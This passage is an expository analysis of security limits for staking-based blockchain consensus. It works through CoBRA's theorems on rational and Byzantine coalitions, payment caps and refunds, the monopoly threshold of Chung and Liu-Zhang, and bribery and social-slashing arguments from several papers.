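The quorum can be at most n − t, which equals k + h, because the Byzantine participants may stay silent. The smaller side of a two-way fork has up to t + k + ⌊h/2⌋ votes. This reaches k + h exactly when t ≥ ⌈h/2⌉, or equivalently n ≤ 3t + k. The first condition does not depend on k, the number of rational participants, because the protocol needs their votes to keep running and the coalition uses the same votes to fork.

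The rest of the proof shows that slashing cannot deter such a fork. Every ledger of this kind lets owners withdraw their stake after a waiting period, say three weeks. The attacker keeps the two honest groups apart for four weeks, and the coalition members request their withdrawals on both branches. As in the proof that TRAP needs baiting, neither group can tell the other from crashed machines, so both continue confirming blocks, including those with the withdrawals. When the groups reconnect, the proofs of fraud identify the thieves, but they have already withdrawn their stake, so even a theft of one dollar would have been profitable.

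Neither a longer waiting period nor waiting by merchants solves the problem, because partial synchrony sets no limit on how long the groups can be unable to communicate. Merchants also cannot insist on more than n − t signatures, since the Byzantine participants might never sign. A four-week outage is unlikely, and operators would notice it, but a guarantee under partial synchrony has to cover it.

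With 100 participants, t = 33 and a quorum of 67, the ledger is safe if the other 67 participants are honest, because a fork would need 68 honest votes, 34 on each side. If one of the 67 becomes rational, h falls to 66 and the theorem applies. Each side of the fork then reaches the quorum with 33 Byzantine votes, one rational vote and 33 honest ones. The coalition has 34 members, just over a third of the participants.

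### A theft larger than any reward

The first theorem does not rule out tolerating coalitions with fewer Byzantine members. If 20 Byzantine and 14 rational participants conspire, h is still 66, but t is well below 33. A fork then needs the help of several rational members, and a protocol could try to win some of them over by baiting, as TRAP does.

The second theorem rules this out if nothing limits how much the members can spend. It states that no quorum protocol works under partial synchrony when

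q ≤ t + k + ⌊h/2⌋.

This is the overlap rule, C ≥ 2q − n, in another form. If a coalition has enough votes to fork, a large enough theft makes forking worthwhile.

A reward for betrayal must be paid from the stakes of the members who signed a certificate, which total qD. With a quorum q of 67 and a stake D of 100,000 dollars each, the total is 6.7 million dollars. A member who can double-spend more than that therefore prefers the fork to any reward these stakes could fund.

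The money may be the member's own, a bribe from a dishonest customer, or rewards from the ledger, since a member that has spent all its coins can earn and spend new ones for as long as the network stays divided. Rewards matter mainly for the proof, because a member who earned $10,000 a month would need about 56 years to reach $6.7 million. A participant with a large fortune and a small stake is a more realistic threat.

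With a quorum of 67 out of 100, the second theorem limits the coalition to 33 members, no matter how few of them are Byzantine. Raising this limit requires a larger quorum, a cap on the possible gain, or a more reliable network.

### The two-thirds limit

Suppose now that every message arrives within a known time, Δ*. Honest participants on different branches then discover a fork soon enough to confiscate the stakes. Even so, no quorum protocol works if

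t ≥ h.

The quorum can still be at most k + h, and the coalition has k + t members. If t is at least h, the coalition is a quorum by itself. It can then create any number of branches, as 81 members out of 101 can in SNARE, so no stake is sure to deter it.

If 33 of 100 participants are Byzantine and 33 are rational, 34 are honest and the theorem does not apply. If one of those 34 is rational instead, 33 honest participants remain and the coalition has 67 members, which is the quorum. The limit for a coalition is therefore two thirds, twice as high as under partial synchrony.

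This argument depends on merchants not comparing certificates. *CoBRA* mentions an earlier scheme by Sridhar and colleagues in which merchants avoid accepting conflicting ledgers by communicating with one another and waiting three times the maximum delay. That scheme requires every merchant to stay connected and to wait that long for each payment.

A further theorem applies to coalitions between one third and two thirds. If nothing limits the members' spending, no protocol can both resist them and make every payment final before an extra Δ* has passed. Until then, honest participants may know as little about the other branch as they would under partial synchrony. The ledger must therefore delay some payments or limit their value.

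### A cap on recent payments

CoBRA does both. It adds rules to an existing protocol with n = 3f + 1 and a quorum of 2f + 1, and withstands up to f Byzantine participants in a coalition of up to 2f. With 100 participants, that means 33 Byzantine members in a coalition of 66. The rules are:

1. A participant that receives a certified block notes the time and forwards the certificate to everyone.
2. Once the block is Δ* old, the participant finalizes it, unless a conflicting certificate has appeared.
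3. The participant finalizes newer blocks immediately only if the payments in them add up to no more than D.
4. For each block it finalizes, the participant signs a finality vote, which later blocks record. A merchant accepts a payment once the ledger has recorded 67 such votes for it.
5. A participant that sees conflicting certificates stops finalizing blocks. Anyone who signed finality votes for both sides can no longer withdraw its stake.

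Withdrawals take longer than 2Δ*. Suppose Δ* is one hour, and at noon the coalition of 66 uses the vote of an honest participant, Anna, to complete a block that pays merchant A. Just before one o'clock it uses the vote of another, Ben, to complete a block that pays merchant B. Anna's certificate has not reached Ben yet, and his may not reach her until almost two o'clock. If withdrawals took only an hour, the coalition could take back its stakes before she found out.

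At one o'clock, Anna finalizes her block in full because it is an hour old. Ben's block is still new, so he finalizes at most D of it. A coin counts as stolen only if the coalition spends it on both branches, so the coalition can steal at most D.

The coalition of 66 needs only one honest vote per branch, so it can give each of the 34 honest participants a separate ledger. The members can cover their payments on one ledger, and each of the other 33 lets them spend at most D again, for a total of 33D. If the Byzantine members give away their share, each of the 33 rational members gains D and loses a stake of D. With stakes of 100,000 dollars, the coalition steals 3.3 million dollars and each rational member breaks even. Rational participants in this model deviate only for a strictly larger payoff, so they do not join the coalition.

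Smaller coalitions can be just as profitable for their members. In the table, each coalition has 33 Byzantine members and a varying number of rational members. Rational participants outside the coalition vote honestly.

| Rational members in the coalition | Outside votes needed per branch | Most branches possible | Gain per rational member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33 | 2 | D |
| 2 | 32 | 2 | 0.50D |
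| 17 | 17 | 2 | 0.06D |
| 25 | 9 | 4 | 0.12D |
| 32 | 2 | 17 | 0.50D |
| 33 | 1 | 34 | D |

A lone rational member gains as much as each of the 33 does, because it can create only one extra branch but keeps all the proceeds. A cap above D would make the attack profitable in both cases.

The cap is low compared with the money that secures the ledger. If one hundred participants lock up a total of 10 million dollars, the ledger can finalize only 100,000 dollars of new payments at once. Payments by honest customers count toward the cap, and adding participants with the same stake does not raise it.

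The cap also requires participants to know what each payment is worth. This is easy for the ledger's own currency but difficult for other tokens or digital collectibles. *CoBRA* suggests that the sender include an estimate. A recipient who disagrees with it can wait 2Δ* instead.

If Δ* is too short, an outage can outlast it, and rational members can again fork the ledger and leave with their stakes, although the underlying protocol would still withstand 33 Byzantine participants if everyone else were honest. If Δ* is too long, large payments wait longer, and the same cap has to cover more hours of trade.

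### Lifting the cap

The worst case of 34 branches requires honest participants to be spread very thinly. If a ledger carries many more than 67 signatures, most honest participants must be on it, and few are left for other branches. CoBRA therefore raises the cap according to the number of different participants who have signed blocks on the ledger within the last Δ*. If 2f + 1 + i have signed, the cap is

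D · f/(f − i)

when i is more than f/4, and it disappears when i is more than (f + 1)/2. For 100 participants, this gives the following limits:

| Participants who have signed | Honest signers, at least | Cap |
|---|---|---|
| 67 to 75 | 1 to 9 | D |
| 76 | 10 | 1.4D |
| 80 | 14 | 1.7D |
| 84 | 18 | 2.1D |
| 85 or more | 19 or more | none |

The last row corresponds to about five sixths of the participants. At most 66 of the 85 signers belong to the coalition, so at least 19 of the 34 honest participants have signed. At most 15 honest participants remain, so no rival ledger can also collect 85 signatures. The coalition could still give each of the 15 a separate branch, but each branch would have the ordinary cap. The theft would come to 15D, or about 0.45D for each of the 33 rational members, less than half the stake each would lose.

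*CoBRA* tests how often a real ledger would meet this condition by counting signatures on one million consecutive blocks of Cosmos, a blockchain that uses a two-thirds quorum. More than 99 percent of the blocks had over five-sixths participation. The longest run below that level was 147 blocks, or about 15 minutes at six seconds per block. Cosmos handled a median of 17 million dollars in transactions per day, or about 180,000 dollars per 15 minutes. The smallest stake of any active participant was about 470,000 dollars, so the ordinary cap would have covered an average 15-minute period.

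For Ethereum, CoBRA uses daily average participation from Beaconscan, a public statistics site, rather than counts of individual blocks. These averages were consistently above 99 percent.

These figures describe normal operation. Sixteen of the 100 participants could bring back the cap by staying silent, and silence leaves no evidence for punishing them. The cap would then have to cover all payments within Δ*, not just those in a 15-minute dip. At the median volume, 470,000 dollars corresponds to about 40 minutes of trade on Cosmos, so a Δ* longer than that would delay some payments even on a typical day. A single payment of half a million dollars would be delayed however short Δ* was.

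### Rewards that discourage censorship

Stopping forks does not prevent the selective silence that Srivastava and Gujar described. A coalition can still keep a payment off the ledger by refusing to vote for honest leaders' blocks. When a quorum is 67 of 100 participants, 33 Byzantine participants can do this by bribing one rational participant.

CoBRA makes this expensive by pooling transaction fees over 100 rounds, in which each participant leads once. The protocol pays out the fees only if at least 67 different leaders have completed a block. A coalition has at most 66 members, so if it blocks every honest leader, nobody earns anything. The Byzantine members then have to pay the bribe from past rewards, which they cannot replace while the censorship continues. When those rewards run out, rational participants vote for honest leaders again, and one of those leaders includes the payment.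 The payout also shrinks when leaders leave out other participants' votes, which gives rational leaders a reason to include those votes.

If the protocol chooses leaders at random, some participants may not get a turn in 100 rounds, so the fee period has to be longer. *CoBRA* uses the formula n(ln n + λ) for the number of rounds, where n is the number of participants and the chance of missing somebody is at most e^(−λ). With 100 participants and λ = 10, about 1,460 rounds give everyone at least one turn with a probability above 99.99 percent.

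The proof shows that censorship must end eventually, but it gives no useful deadline. In an ordinary fee period, the 33 Byzantine participants earn 33 shares of the fees. They need to bribe only one rational participant, which costs slightly more than the single share that participant gives up. Fees saved over an ordinary year could therefore pay for about 32 years of censorship. With 23 Byzantine participants, the attackers would have to bribe 11 rational participants, and a year's savings would pay for about two years of censorship.

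### Refunds when deterrence fails

If 34 or more of the 100 participants are Byzantine, they can fork the ledger without help from rational members, and losing their stakes may not deter them. CoBRA then offers merchants a refund instead of preventing the fork. It can offer refunds with up to 66 Byzantine participants, if those participants want the ledger to keep running when they are not attacking it.

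The cap ensures that the offenders' stakes can cover the refund. A fork lets the coalition double-spend at most 33D, while two quorums of 67 overlap in at least 34 participants, whose stakes add up to at least 34D. After discovering the fork, honest participants exchange the certificates they have seen and exclude the proven offenders. This leaves at most 66 participants, at least 34 of them honest. The honest majority can then agree on a list of all the blocks that any merchant may have accepted.

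The participants then return to the last state before the fork and process all the branches in a fixed order. Suppose a thief spent the same 50,000 dollars at shops A and B. Shop A's payment goes through, but shop B's fails for lack of funds, so the protocol pays shop B from the confiscated stakes and burns the rest. The ledger resumes once at least 34 participants without proven offenses have signed the new state.

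During recovery, participants take turns proposing the list, and each turn lasts 8Δ*. If 66 Byzantine participants have their turns before the first honest one, recovery takes about 540Δ*, which is nine hours if Δ* is one minute. Merchants also depend on the delay limit. *CoBRA* cites a proof by Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden that, under partial synchrony, no recovery procedure can limit how much of the ledger it may have to undo.

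### Why 60 percent does not contradict one third

The one-third limit seems to conflict with SNARE's finalization round, which withstands coalitions of 60 out of 101 under partial synchrony and without deposits. The difference lies in the number of Byzantine participants. The first theorem rules out coalitions of n − 2t or more, and the theorem for synchronous networks rules out those of n − t or more. Both limits rise as t falls:

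| Participants n | Byzantine participants t | Largest possible quorum | Coalition limit under partial synchrony | Coalition limit with a known delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33 | 67 | 33 | 66 |
| 100 | 24 | 76 | 51 | 75 |
| 101 | 20 | 81 | 60 | 80 |
| 100 | 10 | 90 | 79 | 89 |

The first row has the familiar limits of one third and two thirds, where the protocol has to survive as many Byzantine participants as possible. The second row matches pRFT's quorum, and the third matches SNARE's. When a coalition of 60 attacks SNARE, at least 41 participants are honest. The first theorem does not apply, because at most 20 members are Byzantine and half of 41, rounded up, is 21. The second does not apply either, because the smaller side of a fork would have only 60 + 20 = 80 votes.

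For ledgers with fewer Byzantine participants, *CoBRA* follows Malkhi and colleagues in recommending that merchants wait for n − t votes instead of two thirds. By the overlap rule, this prevents forks as long as k is less than n − 3t. With 101 participants and t = 20, the ledger can tolerate 40 rational members, who form a coalition of 60 with the Byzantine ones. The ledger then relies on rational participants to vote to earn their rewards.

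TRAP keeps the two-thirds quorum, so it has to avoid the theorems in another way. Its condition n > 3k/2 + 3t is stricter than n > 3t + k, so the first theorem never applies to the coalitions TRAP covers, but the second does. In TRAP's running example, a coalition of 45 can bring the smaller side of a fork to 72 votes, more than the 67 it needs. TRAP is safe there only if the designer knows G and has set the deposits accordingly, as it assumes.

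This assumption is reasonable for a single decision, but on a continuously running ledger the gain can accumulate. If each block contains $10 million in payments and the attacker keeps the honest groups apart for 100 blocks, G could reach $1 billion. The deposit in TRAP's example would then have to rise from about $71,400 to $7.1 million.

SNARE's range above 60 also assumes that nobody can withdraw their stake before the payments become final. A coalition of 20 Byzantine and 45 rational members leaves 36 honest participants. Half of 36 is 18, so the first theorem applies as well as the second. The first theorem's proof lets coalition members withdraw their stakes during the fork, but does not consider a reward for betraying the coalition. In SNARE, baiters reveal the fraud before the payments become final, so the deposits can still be confiscated if they have stayed locked until then. The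 small deposits that Ranchal-Pedrosa and Marsh calculate therefore depend on both a known gain and locked stakes.

STAKE's small deposits depend on the assumption that attempts to divide the network usually fail. The theorems in *CoBRA*, by contrast, require a protocol to work in every run, so one successful attack is enough to show that it fails. *CoBRA* leaves to future work the case where a network divides only with some probability.

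On a network with a known delay, a cap could also supply the value of G that TRAP and SNARE need. If a ledger using SNARE allowed at most 10 million dollars of new payments to become final within the delay, deposits of 11,500 dollars would be enough, by SNARE's formula, to deter the coalition of 65. With the same deposits, CoBRA's ordinary cap would be 11,500 dollars. But SNARE's deposits deter that coalition only if its members expect at least two others to bait, while CoBRA's cap makes the fork unprofitable whatever they expect.

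## When the coalition controls the punishment

CoBRA's cap deters a fork only if honest participants can confiscate the offenders' stakes, and the deposits in TRAP and SNARE deter one only under the same condition. On most ledgers, a confiscation is an entry in the ledger, so a coalition large enough to choose the entries can leave it out. Chung and Liu-Zhang prove that rational participants can then organize a double spend without risking their stakes, no matter how large the stakes or how small the gain.

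### Looking for accomplices

The usual argument for slashing is that it deters would-be thieves from looking for accomplices. Nobody can double spend alone, so a thief has to find out whether enough others will join. Without penalties, the thief can vote for both merchant A's payment and merchant B's, wait to see who does the same, and lose nothing if too few follow. With slashing, the two signatures cost the thief its stake. It has to incriminate itself before it knows whether the attack can work, so a rational participant should never begin.

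Chung and Liu-Zhang answer that participants can state their intentions before they sign anything punishable. They also point out that a penalty imposed by the protocol takes effect only when participants confirm a block that contains it. Participants facing a penalty can therefore vote on it, unlike a borrower whose bank seizes the collateral after a default.

Chung and Liu-Zhang define the monopoly threshold as the smallest voting weight with which any coalition can be sure of confirming any two conflicting blocks while also deciding which transactions enter the ledger on every branch. A coalition of that weight can fork the ledger and keep the penalties for the fork from being recorded on any branch.

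The attack begins with each rational participant declaring that it will take part if enough others do. A public tally of these declarations closes at a deadline. If they fall short of the monopoly threshold, everyone keeps following the protocol, and no one can lose a stake because no one has voted twice. If they reach the threshold, the coalition members fork the ledger, leave out every penalty and take back their stakes on both branches.

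Let ε be what each member gains from the fork. Following this plan earns every rational participant ε if together they reach the threshold, and 0 if they do not. No member can do better by deviating alone. If they reach the threshold, ε is the most that anyone can earn in the model, and a member who stays honest while the rest go ahead gets 0. If they fall short, all the rational participants have already declared, so no single member can supply the missing weight. The result holds whichever participants are rational, so nobody needs to know beforehand how many others are willing.

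The result does not depend on the size of the stake, because coalition members never lose it. A gain of one dollar is enough to support the attack even if each participant has staked a million.

Universal honesty is also an equilibrium, because one declaration alone achieves nothing. But honesty pays less, and declaring costs nothing. A coalition will tend to settle on the equilibrium that pays its members more, as Srivastava and Gujar argue about TRAP.

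### What the theorem takes for granted

The proof assumes that every declaration, block and withdrawal goes through on time. It also assumes that the committee stays fixed for a set period, that members withdraw their stakes when the period ends, and that everyone who made a declaration receives part of the gain, even if they then do nothing. It further assumes that making transactions and locking up money cost nothing, that the currency's price stays constant, and that nobody intervenes from outside the protocol.

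Withdrawal times matter most in practice. If owners have to wait three weeks to withdraw their stakes, the coalition must keep every penalty off both branches for that long, while the merchants it robbed complain in public.

The model also assumes that every participant is either honest or rational. A Byzantine participant could declare, wait for the others to sign conflicting votes, and then refuse to help. If the coalition had exactly the weight it needed, the remaining members would have incriminated themselves and be unable to block the penalties. A cautious coalition would therefore want spare members, but it could not know how many it needed.

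Making the declarations punishable would not necessarily help, because Chung and Liu-Zhang extend the result to anonymous declarations. A slashing rule that never punishes honest participants cannot be used to punish any particular participant for an anonymous declaration. Each declaration must then come with a deposit of at least 2ε, so that nobody profits from faking a large coalition under several names.

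### Where an 80 percent quorum puts the threshold

Chung and Liu-Zhang don't give the monopoly threshold for particular quorums, but it follows from the voting rule. A coalition can be sure of confirming any block only if it is a quorum by itself, so with 101 participants and a quorum of 81, the threshold is 81.

The same reasoning applies to the other protocols, and all their guarantees stop short of it:

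| Protocol | Participants | Monopoly threshold | Largest coalition covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAP | 100 | 67 | 49 |
| pRFT | 100 | 76 | 49 |
| CoBRA | 100 | 67 | 66 |
| SNARE, finalization round | 101 | 81 | 60 |
| SNARE, one winner drawn by lottery | 101 | 81 | 74 |
| SNARE, fixed reward | 101 | 81 | 80 |

So the theorem contradicts none of these guarantees. SNARE's protection up to 60 involves no penalties, so it would hold even if the theorem contradicted the others. The theorem does refute the common claim that a ledger is as secure as the money staked on it, whoever holds the stakes.

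Coalitions below the threshold can still obstruct their own punishment. With a quorum of 81, any 21 participants can block a penalty by refusing to vote for blocks that contain it. This is the selective silence that Srivastava and Gujar described, used here to censor penalties. The coalition's members need honest votes to confirm their own withdrawals, but honest participants normally vote for any valid block, including one that omits a penalty. Suppose 65 participants have forked the ledger and the two sides have reconnected. If the 36 honest participants follow the ordinary rules, the coalition needs only 16 of their votes to let its members leave with their stakes.

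A protocol can prevent this by requiring honest participants to reject blocks that omit a penalty they know about. Neither side can then confirm anything, so the ledger stops with the stakes still locked. SNARE's version with deposits avoids the stalemate because the participants exclude the 61 proven fraudsters before they settle the reward, so the fraudsters can't vote on their own punishment.

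### Deposits that guarantee loyalty

Rewards for betrayal could break up a coalition, even above the monopoly threshold. But Chung and Liu-Zhang prove that the attack remains an equilibrium if the members cancel those rewards by posting the side deposits mentioned in connection with SNARE.

In the coalition of 65, each member's side deposit of 690,000 dollars is 60 times the ordinary deposit of 11,500. Together the members would lock up about 45 million dollars to steal 10 million, although they would pay only to borrow the money for a few weeks. Small operators might not be able to raise that much, but a company that ran many of the machines could.

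However, the proof covers only coalitions that can block every penalty, and 65 members are too few for that. If their fork succeeded and honest participants then penalized even one of them, all 65 would lose their side deposits. Each rational member would have gained $222,000 and lost $690,000. When a coalition is below the monopoly threshold, this agreement discourages the attack as well as the betrayal, unless the members can withdraw their stakes before the two sides of the fork reconnect.

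An agreement that took only the betrayer's deposit would not have this drawback. Chung and Liu-Zhang do not analyze one, but SNARE would have little margin against it, because SNARE uses the smallest deposits that make betrayal more profitable than loyalty. In a coalition of 61, deposits of 4,100 dollars each fund a reward of 246,000, only 2,000 more than a loyal member would steal. Losing a side deposit of 3,000 dollars for betrayal would therefore make loyalty more profitable. A designer worried about such agreements would need larger deposits than the formula gives.

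### When punishment can work

Chung and Liu-Zhang study how a coalition forms. In *The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus* (2024), Budish, Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden start with an attacker that already controls a share of the stake and ask when a protocol can make that attacker pay. They require a fork to cost the attacker part of its investment and honest participants nothing, even if the currency keeps its price.

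They concentrate on what happens after an attack because preparing one is cheap. The attacker has to hold a large stake only while the attack lasts, and according to Budish's earlier work, this costs less than twice what the network pays its participants over the same time. If the network pays out a million dollars a day, holding enough stake for an hour costs less than about 83,000 dollars.

Whether an attacker can be punished depends on the network and on who is online. Some ledgers, including Bitcoin, keep running however many honest participants go offline. On such a ledger, an attacker with half the resources can build a second history in private and publish it later. Someone who joins afterwards sees two histories with equal support and cannot tell which group was honest. Any rule that punished the attacker would also punish the honest group if the roles were reversed, so no such ledger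 can meet the requirement once the attacker holds half. Ledgers with a fixed quorum avoid this problem because they stop when too many participants are silent.

The same limit applies under partial synchrony, where the attacker can withdraw its stake before it is punished, as in CoBRA's proof. If a ledger has to keep running with a share ρ of the stake against it, no protocol can guarantee that an attacker with 1 − 2ρ of the stake will be punished. For a ledger with an 80 percent quorum, ρ is 20 percent, so that attacker holds 60 percent of the stake.

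SNARE's deposits above 60 percent do not contradict this theorem, because its attacker acts as a single Byzantine participant, whom no reward can tempt, whereas SNARE relies on rational members to betray the coalition.

If every message arrives within a known time, a protocol can punish any attacker with less than 1 − ρ of the stake. Budish and colleagues prove this with a protocol that votes in three stages instead of the usual two, so that proofs of guilt reach all honest participants before the offenders can withdraw their stake. With a two-thirds quorum, the offenders lose at least a third of all the stake. An attacker who held 60 percent of the stake would therefore keep at most about 27 percent of the total.

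This protocol also addresses the objection that the offenders control their own punishment. Once honest participants have the proofs, they stop the ledger and agree on a new starting point that excludes the offenders. More than half of the remaining stake must sign it. With 101 participants and a quorum of 81, removing 61 offenders from a coalition of 80 leaves 40 participants, 21 of them honest. With a coalition of 81, only 20 of the 40 would be honest, which is not a majority. The limit of 80 percent therefore falls at the monopoly threshold. An earlier result by Tas and colleagues, which Budish and colleagues translate into their model, rules out any protocol that exceeds this limit.

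### Does a fall in the currency's price deter an attack?

Attackers who keep their stakes may still lose money if users abandon the currency. Budish and colleagues say there is only weak evidence that double spends cause price crashes. In *The cryptoeconomics of slashing*, a 2023 essay for the venture capital firm a16z crypto, Kannan and Deb argue that even a guaranteed crash may not deter an attack, because it hurts everyone equally, whether or not they took part.

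Suppose 100 participants have each staked 100,000 dollars and earn 100 dollars for voting honestly. An attacker needs 34 of them. It promises each participant 101 dollars if they cooperate and the attack fails, and one dollar if they cooperate and it succeeds. A participant who expects the attack to fail prefers 101 dollars to 100. One who expects it to succeed will lose the 100,000 dollars anyway, so they are one dollar better off cooperating. If all 100 accept, the attacker pays 100 dollars in total and destroys 10 million dollars of the participants' stakes.

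Kannan and Deb describe accepting the bribe as best whatever the others do, but this fails when exactly 33 others have accepted. The next participant then decides whether the attack succeeds, and refusing saves 100,000 dollars. The bribe therefore works only on participants who do not expect to be decisive. A single owner with more than a third of the stake is always decisive, so a possible crash should deter that owner more than it deters a hundred small ones.

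Chung and Liu-Zhang leave the price out of their model. If exactly 81 participants had declared, any one of them could prevent the crash by dropping out, and a gain of one dollar would not be enough to keep them in. With 85, the attack would go ahead even if one of them dropped out, and joining would still be profitable.

Slashing changes the size of the bribe needed because it penalizes only the guilty participants. A participant who refuses the bribe keeps its 100,000 dollars on the surviving branch, so the attacker has to offer each of the 34 at least that much, or 3.4 million dollars in total. With 101 participants and a quorum of 81, the attacker would need to bribe 61 of them, at a cost of 6.1 million dollars. Chung and Liu-Zhang note that this calculation assumes the penalties take effect on a branch that people continue to use.

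### Enforcement from outside the ledger

When a coalition is at or above the monopoly threshold, someone other than the participants has to choose that branch. One possibility is social slashing, in which people agree to restart the chain without the offenders' stakes, as Helius described for Solana. a16z crypto argues that the threat alone deters attacks if people believe it. Newcomers can check the conflicting signatures themselves, so they don't have to trust those who organized the punishment. Censorship leaves no signatures, so newcomers can't check an accusation of it this way. Chung and Liu-Zhang exclude social slashing from their analysis but suggest that it may be the only effective remedy after an attack like the one they describe.

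Users also need a way to decide which branch came first. Deb, Raynor and Kannan (2024) propose in *STAKESURE* that a merchant wait for a short reversion period after a payment becomes final. People may disagree about the order of two branches that appear almost at once, but if a rival appears only after the period has ended, everyone already knows the original and ignores the rival. The merchant is then safe even from a coalition of 81, because the coalition cannot change what users have seen. The rule depends on enough users watching the ledger continuously and being able to compare what they see.

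It also reduces how much stake a ledger needs. In June 2023, Ethereum had about 33 billion dollars staked and 410 billion dollars in assets. A coalition that forks the ledger cannot steal all of those assets, because most transactions happen entirely on the ledger, and undoing them restores both sides. The coalition profits by undoing payments that triggered something elsewhere, such as a bank transfer from an exchange. *STAKESURE* calculates that slashing a third of the stake is enough if such payments total less than 11 billion dollars within one reversion period, not counting payments to merchants who wait. The paper also proposes using confiscated stakes to insure users instead of destroying the money. But the insurance fund would be empty if the coalition had already withdrawn its stake.

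A network can also keep its stakes on a different ledger. In EigenLayer, a system built on Ethereum, participants in a smaller network can pledge coins that Ethereum holds. If they sign conflicting votes, Ethereum's participants confiscate the coins. Even someone who owned all the stake in the smaller network could not prevent this without also controlling Ethereum. Ethereum itself has no larger ledger to provide this protection. *STAKESURE* was written by three people who work for EigenLabs, the company behind EigenLayer, so they have a commercial interest in this solution.

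Outside enforcement takes time, and stakes have to stay locked until it is finished. Budish and colleagues justify Ethereum's long withdrawal delays on these grounds, saying the delays should roughly match the time honest operators would need to reach one another by other means in an emergency. A known limit on that time also bounds the damage. *Beyond Optimal Fault Tolerance* (2025) describes a recovery procedure that undoes at most the last 2Δ* of ledger history, where Δ* is the limit. If operators can always reach one another within a day, a payment more than two days old is safe from the recovery.

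### Bribes that slashing does not reach

Some ways of weakening a ledger break no rule, so their cost depends little on how much participants have staked. In *Bribers, Bribers on The Chain, Is Resisting All in Vain?*, Soóki-Tóth, Seres and colleagues (2025) wrote and tested contracts that pay Ethereum's validators for votes or for leaving the network, neither of which is a slashable offense.

At July 2025 prices, the measured fees were about 5 to 8 dollars for setting up a contract and less than 3 dollars for making or accepting an offer. The bribe amounts come from a model, in which an attacker would have to pay less than 0.09 ether in total, or about 334 dollars, to displace a block that Ethereum has recently added but not yet made final. The total is this low because each validator gives up only the small reward for one correct vote.

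That price depends on many validators being willing to take bribes. By the study's formula, an attacker with 20 percent of the stake succeeds only if the holders of about 42 percent of the remaining stake take bribes. The attacker must also be due to propose two blocks in a row. A merchant who waits for finality loses nothing. Soóki-Tóth and colleagues accept that the full value of the stakes protects Ethereum against a long-term takeover.

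Paying validators to leave is far more expensive. In the model, each departure costs 9.23 ether, or about 34,000 dollars. An owner with 23.9 percent of the stake would have to pay about 318,000 validators to leave in order to reach 33 percent, at a total cost of nearly 11 billion dollars. The extra staking rewards would not cover that cost, so only someone with another motive would try it.

Departures matter because every threshold is a share of the committee's size, which can change. With 101 participants and a quorum of 81, a coalition of 60 cannot fork SNARE's finalization round because any two quorums share at least 61 members. If five honest participants accept money to leave and the protocol adjusts to 96 participants and a quorum of 77, two quorums can share as few as 58 members, so the same coalition can fork the ledger.
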